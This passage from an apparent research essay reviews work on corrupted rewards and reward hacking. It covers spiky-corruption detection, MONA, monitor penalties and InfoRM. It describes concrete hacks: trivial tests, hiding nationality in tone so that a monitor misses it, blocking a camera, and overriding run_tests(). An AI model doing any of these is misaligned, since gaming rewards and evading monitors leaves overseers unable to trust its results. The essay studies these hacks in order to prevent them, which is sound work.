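The reported totals are consistent with the layout of the grids and episodes of eight steps. An agent that walks to a false corner collects 6 three times, then enters the corner and can stay there for the remaining four steps by pushing against the edge of the board. (Leike and colleagues use the same rule in their grids, where an agent that walks into a wall stays put.) This gives an observed total of 3 × 6 + 5 × 11 = 73 and a true total of 8 × 6 = 48, which both match the reported figures. No eight-step route has a higher observed total on either grid, so ordinary PPO had learned to earn the maximum observed reward instead of the maximum true reward. The new method earned 64, which is the total for the diagonal route and the highest true reward possible.

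One detail of OnTheWay does not fit. The paper's figure prints a true reward of 6 for the two inner corrupt cells, but three considerations indicate that it should be 8:

- The paper's rule for true rewards gives 8 for both cells, as on Corners.
- With 8, the best possible total is the reported 64. With 6, it would be 62.
- Each inner cell is next to a clean cell worth 9. A true reward of 6 would differ from it by 3 across a distance of 1 and break the Lipschitz condition, so the grid would not be a Spiky CRMDP at all.

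The 6 is therefore almost certainly an error in the figure. With 8 in its place, OnTheWay is the more informative of the two tests, because Proposition 3 does not cover it. Every route worth 64 passes through one of the inner corrupt cells, so no optimal policy avoids corruption. The agent can still succeed because each of these cells has a clean neighbour worth 9 and another worth 7. The first implies that the cell's true reward is at least 8 and the second that it is at most 8, so it must be 8. The upper bound on regret from Proposition 2 is then zero.

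The observed reward reported for the new method on OnTheWay also makes sense only on this reading. The raw observed rewards along the diagonal route add up to 67, because one cell shows 11 instead of 8. The paper lists 64 under corrupt reward, so the researchers probably recorded that figure after the method had corrected the false reward.

If the inner cells are worth 8, the two grids have identical true rewards, so ordinary PPO trained on true rewards faced the same task on both. Yet it took 31,410 episodes to train on one and 45,310 on the other, 44 percent more. Unless some other setting differed, that gap is due to chance. The results have no error bars, so the paper gives no other indication of how much training times vary between runs. The new method does look slower on corrupt rewards, but the ratios of 1.8 and 2.1 are very rough.

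The final rewards are more reliable evidence, since they match the best possible totals exactly. They show that the method can work where its assumptions hold, on two boards of 25 cells with a distance that suits the true rewards. Leike and colleagues describe grids like these as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in the real world. Passing is much weaker evidence about real-world behaviour than failing. The abstract claims that the method works with any common reinforcement learning algorithm, but the reported results are only for PPO, so the broader claim rests on the theory.

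The paper links to *safe grid agents*, a public package from the team that can start a training run with a single command and log its results. Its companion, *safe grid gym*, adds toy environments to those of Leike and colleagues. Neither package's documentation gives the true rewards of the inner cells or explains how the detection method counts repeated visits. But the software could be used to repeat each experiment several times, which would show how much of the difference in training time is due to corruption and how much to chance.

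## Corrupted rewards and reward hacking after 2019

The 2019 paper has had little visible influence. No later work appears to build on its detection algorithm or to take up Mancuso and colleagues' priority for future research, letting agents learn the distance. At Google DeepMind, David Lindner later helped develop MONA, a method for preventing some kinds of reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues introduced MONA in a 2025 paper whose review of earlier research on reward tampering includes Everitt's work but not the spiky-corruption project.

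Other researchers approached false rewards differently. Most learning theorists assumed a limit on how much an adversary could corrupt, but made no assumptions about the form of the corruption. Researchers who train language models changed what the models learn from, or tried to detect and penalise reward hacking.

### Limiting the amount of corruption

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues began this theoretical work in 2019 with *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns over many episodes, some of which an adversary corrupts. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such work usually assumes the adversary can change an episode in any way but can change only a limited number of episodes. Lykouris and colleagues' agent doesn't need to know this limit. Its regret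 is close to the best possible when no episodes are corrupted and rises gradually as the total corruption increases.

This agent tolerates corruption without identifying it. Its guarantee suits a sensor that fails occasionally, but not the shower sensor, which is wrong on every visit. If the fault is permanent, every episode is corrupt and the result guarantees nothing. The spiky assumption, by contrast, allows a state to show a false reward forever, provided that the reward stands out from those of clean states.

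*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) gives a much more exact result with the same limitation. A bandit problem is a simpler form of reinforcement learning in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, without moving between states. In the linear version, *d* numbers describe each action, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. In this paper, one adversary chooses the weights. Another sees the agent's action and its clean reward, then falsifies the reward. Its changes cannot total more than a budget B, which the agent knows.

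The extra regret from corruption is proportional to *d* × B, up to minor factors, and an earlier lower bound rules out anything substantially better. With *d* = 10 and a budget of 1,000, the extra regret is about 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per step over a million steps. But suppose the observed reward for one action is always 0.9 too high. An agent that chose that action a million times would need a guarantee for a budget of 900,000, which makes *d* × B nine million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over a million steps can't exceed one million, so the guarantee would be worthless.

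*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) allows corruption to continue indefinitely. At every step, the agent has a fixed probability, below one half, of seeing a reward from an adversary instead of the true one. Like the 2019 algorithm, this one discards values that do not fit, in this case estimates of average reward that fall outside a range of typical values it tracks. However, it relies on most observations being true, so it could not handle the shower sensor either.

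### Assuming what an attack looks like

Banihashem and colleagues come closer to the spiky approach, because they limit the form of the corruption rather than its amount. They consider an attacker who wants the agent to follow a particular policy and changes the rewards just enough to make that policy the best one by a chosen margin. The agent sees only the altered rewards but knows that the attacker made the smallest change that would work.

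The agent can use this knowledge to infer that the policy that now looks best must be the attacker's target. It then works out which true reward functions this kind of attack could have changed into the altered rewards, and chooses the policy whose worst score across those functions is highest. Like the lower and upper bounds in the spiky method, this limits what the true rewards can be without determining them exactly.

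In an example with four states, the best policy has a true score of 0.34 and the attacker's target policy scores −0.42. The defence scores 0.03, which recovers about 60 percent of the loss. Banihashem and colleagues also proved that the defence's true score is never lower than its score under the altered rewards. This guarantee requires the agent to know how the attacker measures the size of a change, which here is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

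The spiky algorithm would be a poor defence against this attacker. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones, so the attacker has a reason to avoid spikes. In the example, the true rewards range from −2.5 to 0.5 and the altered ones from −2.5 to 0.61, so hardly anything looks out of place. Banihashem and colleagues note that any guarantee needs some assumption about the structure of the attack, which is also the lesson of the 2017 No Free Lunch theorem.

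A newer No-Free-Lunch result, from the AAAI conference in January 2026, concerns the work needed to find errors. It models alignment as an exchange of messages that continues until people and AI systems approximately agree on a set of objectives. For systems with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the work can grow exponentially with the number of states if rare states matter. In a large environment, some states will therefore go unchecked, leaving flaws in the reward that an agent can exploit. One recommendation is to concentrate on the states where errors would be most dangerous and to use tests that take advantage of the problem's structure. The Lipschitz condition is such a structure if the designers have a suitable distance.

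### From decoupled approval to MONA

In decoupled approval, a 2020 method developed from decoupled feedback, the agent takes one action and asks a supervisor to approve another, drawn independently from the same policy. If the action it takes tampers with the supervisor's answer, the false approval goes to the other action, so the agent does not learn from it to favour tampering.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent *multi-step* reward hacks, in which at least two steps are needed to obtain the undeserved reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of present and future rewards, so it can learn to prepare a hack now and profit from it later. A MONA agent chooses each action to maximise only

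immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from what the overseer expects to work. A step that prepares a later hack earns no extra reward, even if nobody recognises the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests even if they check very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Its observed reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model received less observed reward but wrote better programs.

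In another setting, the model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then uses only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

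The last setting is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode is meant to end once one box is in the hole, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. An ordinary agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. The MONA agent pushes in a single box, as intended.

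These results depend on keeping approval separate from real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval on the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model finish it, reward hacking returned. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, a model could read the tests and write a program that returns the expected answers. MONA may reduce performance too, because the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

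### Penalising hacks in language models

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied monitoring on a task with a one-step hack. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The tests run inside a function called run_tests(), which the program can replace with its own version that need not test anything.

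An earlier round of experiments on this task, with three training runs per method, looked promising. Before training, the model exploited the loophole in 0.09 percent of its answers. It learned to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it did so about 79 percent of the time. The experiments compared two ways of using a monitor to stop this. A *penalty* subtracts points from answers the monitor flags, while *screening* leaves those answers out of training.

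With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept hacking at about 0 percent and screening kept it at 0.9 percent. In both cases, the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. An imperfect monitor could also work. During training with the penalty, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) was right about 80 percent of the time, and none of the three runs ended in hacking. When the probe screened answers instead, one of three runs ended in hacking. When another language model acted as the judge, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking. The judge's penalty gave better protection, but the model learned less about programming.

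Later results were less encouraging. Wong and colleagues ran each method ten times, and most runs still ended in hacking when the penalty came from a language-model judge or from a probe trained on other kinds of data. These monitors differed from the earlier ones, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, but three runs are too few to establish that a method works.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Those that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random mistakes follow no pattern that training could exploit. A real monitor makes the same mistake repeatedly, like the shower sensor, so the penalty becomes another flawed reward.

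### Whether real hacks are spiky

On this programming task, an honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5 points, so the hack's reward is not unusual in itself. It could still be a spike if similar programs earned much less, but that depends on which programs count as similar.

Suppose the distance between two programs measures how much of their text differs. A program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. Adding two lines that replace run_tests() raises its reward to 3.5, a sharp rise for a small change. But correcting one wrong character in another failing program can produce the same rise, and that program deserves the higher reward. Because the true reward for programming is also spiky under this distance, the 2019 algorithm could not be used to distinguish the correction from the hack.

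A better distance would compare what the programs do. It would put the hacked program next to the same program without the extra lines, since both solve the problem equally badly, and put working programs at least 3 away from both. Only the hack would then violate the Lipschitz condition. But such a distance must already distinguish working programs from broken ones, which is what the tests are for.

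Under this distance, every hack conflicts with every failing program and with nothing else, so the algorithm would identify the hacks only while honest failures outnumbered them. That would be true at the start of training but not after hacks had reached 79 percent of answers. The method that checks one trajectory at a time would not work, because each answer receives only a single reward. It would have to compare different answers to the same problem, which is practical because Wong and colleagues had the model produce 16 answers to each problem at every step.

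Some hacks are easier to see in the total reward than in any single reward. In the grid with the camera, each box earns its usual 1 point, but an agent that pushes both boxes in can collect almost 2 points in an episode that should never yield more than 1. On the loan task, the ordinary model's average score was higher than any model could achieve without using nationality. Designers who knew these limits could notice that something was wrong, but they would be using knowledge about whole episodes, whereas the spiky algorithm compares individual states.

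### Hacks as outliers in a learned representation

Mancuso and colleagues hoped that agents could learn a suitable distance, and the best evidence that they can comes from chat assistants. Developers often train these assistants with a reward model, a program that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The assistant may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by giving repetitive or overly cautious answers.

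Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to represent each answer as a list of numbers. The training favours information that helps to predict human preferences and removes the rest. They then used these representations to look for hacks:

1. Collect answers that the assistant gave before reinforcement learning, and calculate the average and spread of their representations.
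2. Measure how far each new answer is from that average. The Mahalanobis distance, which they use, gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the earlier answers vary little. With only one number per answer, it would be the number of standard deviations from the average.
3. Flag an answer if an ordinary one would be that far away less than 1 percent of the time.

Across four language models and fifteen datasets, hacked answers were consistently much further from the average than normal ones. This result depended heavily on the distance measure used. In a comparison on one of the models, neither straight-line distance nor the angle between representations clearly separated the hacks. The method also did not work on the representations of a standard reward model, where many outliers were not hacks.

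Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training. For one model, on prompts meant to test harmlessness, GPT-4 rated the resulting answers better than those from standard training in 65.8 percent of comparisons and worse in 6.4 percent. GPT-4 had also labeled which answers counted as hacks, so any flaws it consistently misses would affect both findings.

The 2019 algorithm detects spiky corruption by checking whether a state's reward fits the rewards of nearby states, whereas InfoRM checks whether an answer resembles earlier answers, whatever its reward. InfoRM could therefore flag an unusually good answer or miss a hack that resembles ordinary work. A closer test of the 2019 proposal would use InfoRM's learned representation to find similar answers and compare their rewards. The agent would still be relying on more than rewards, because InfoRM learns its representation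 from human judgements.
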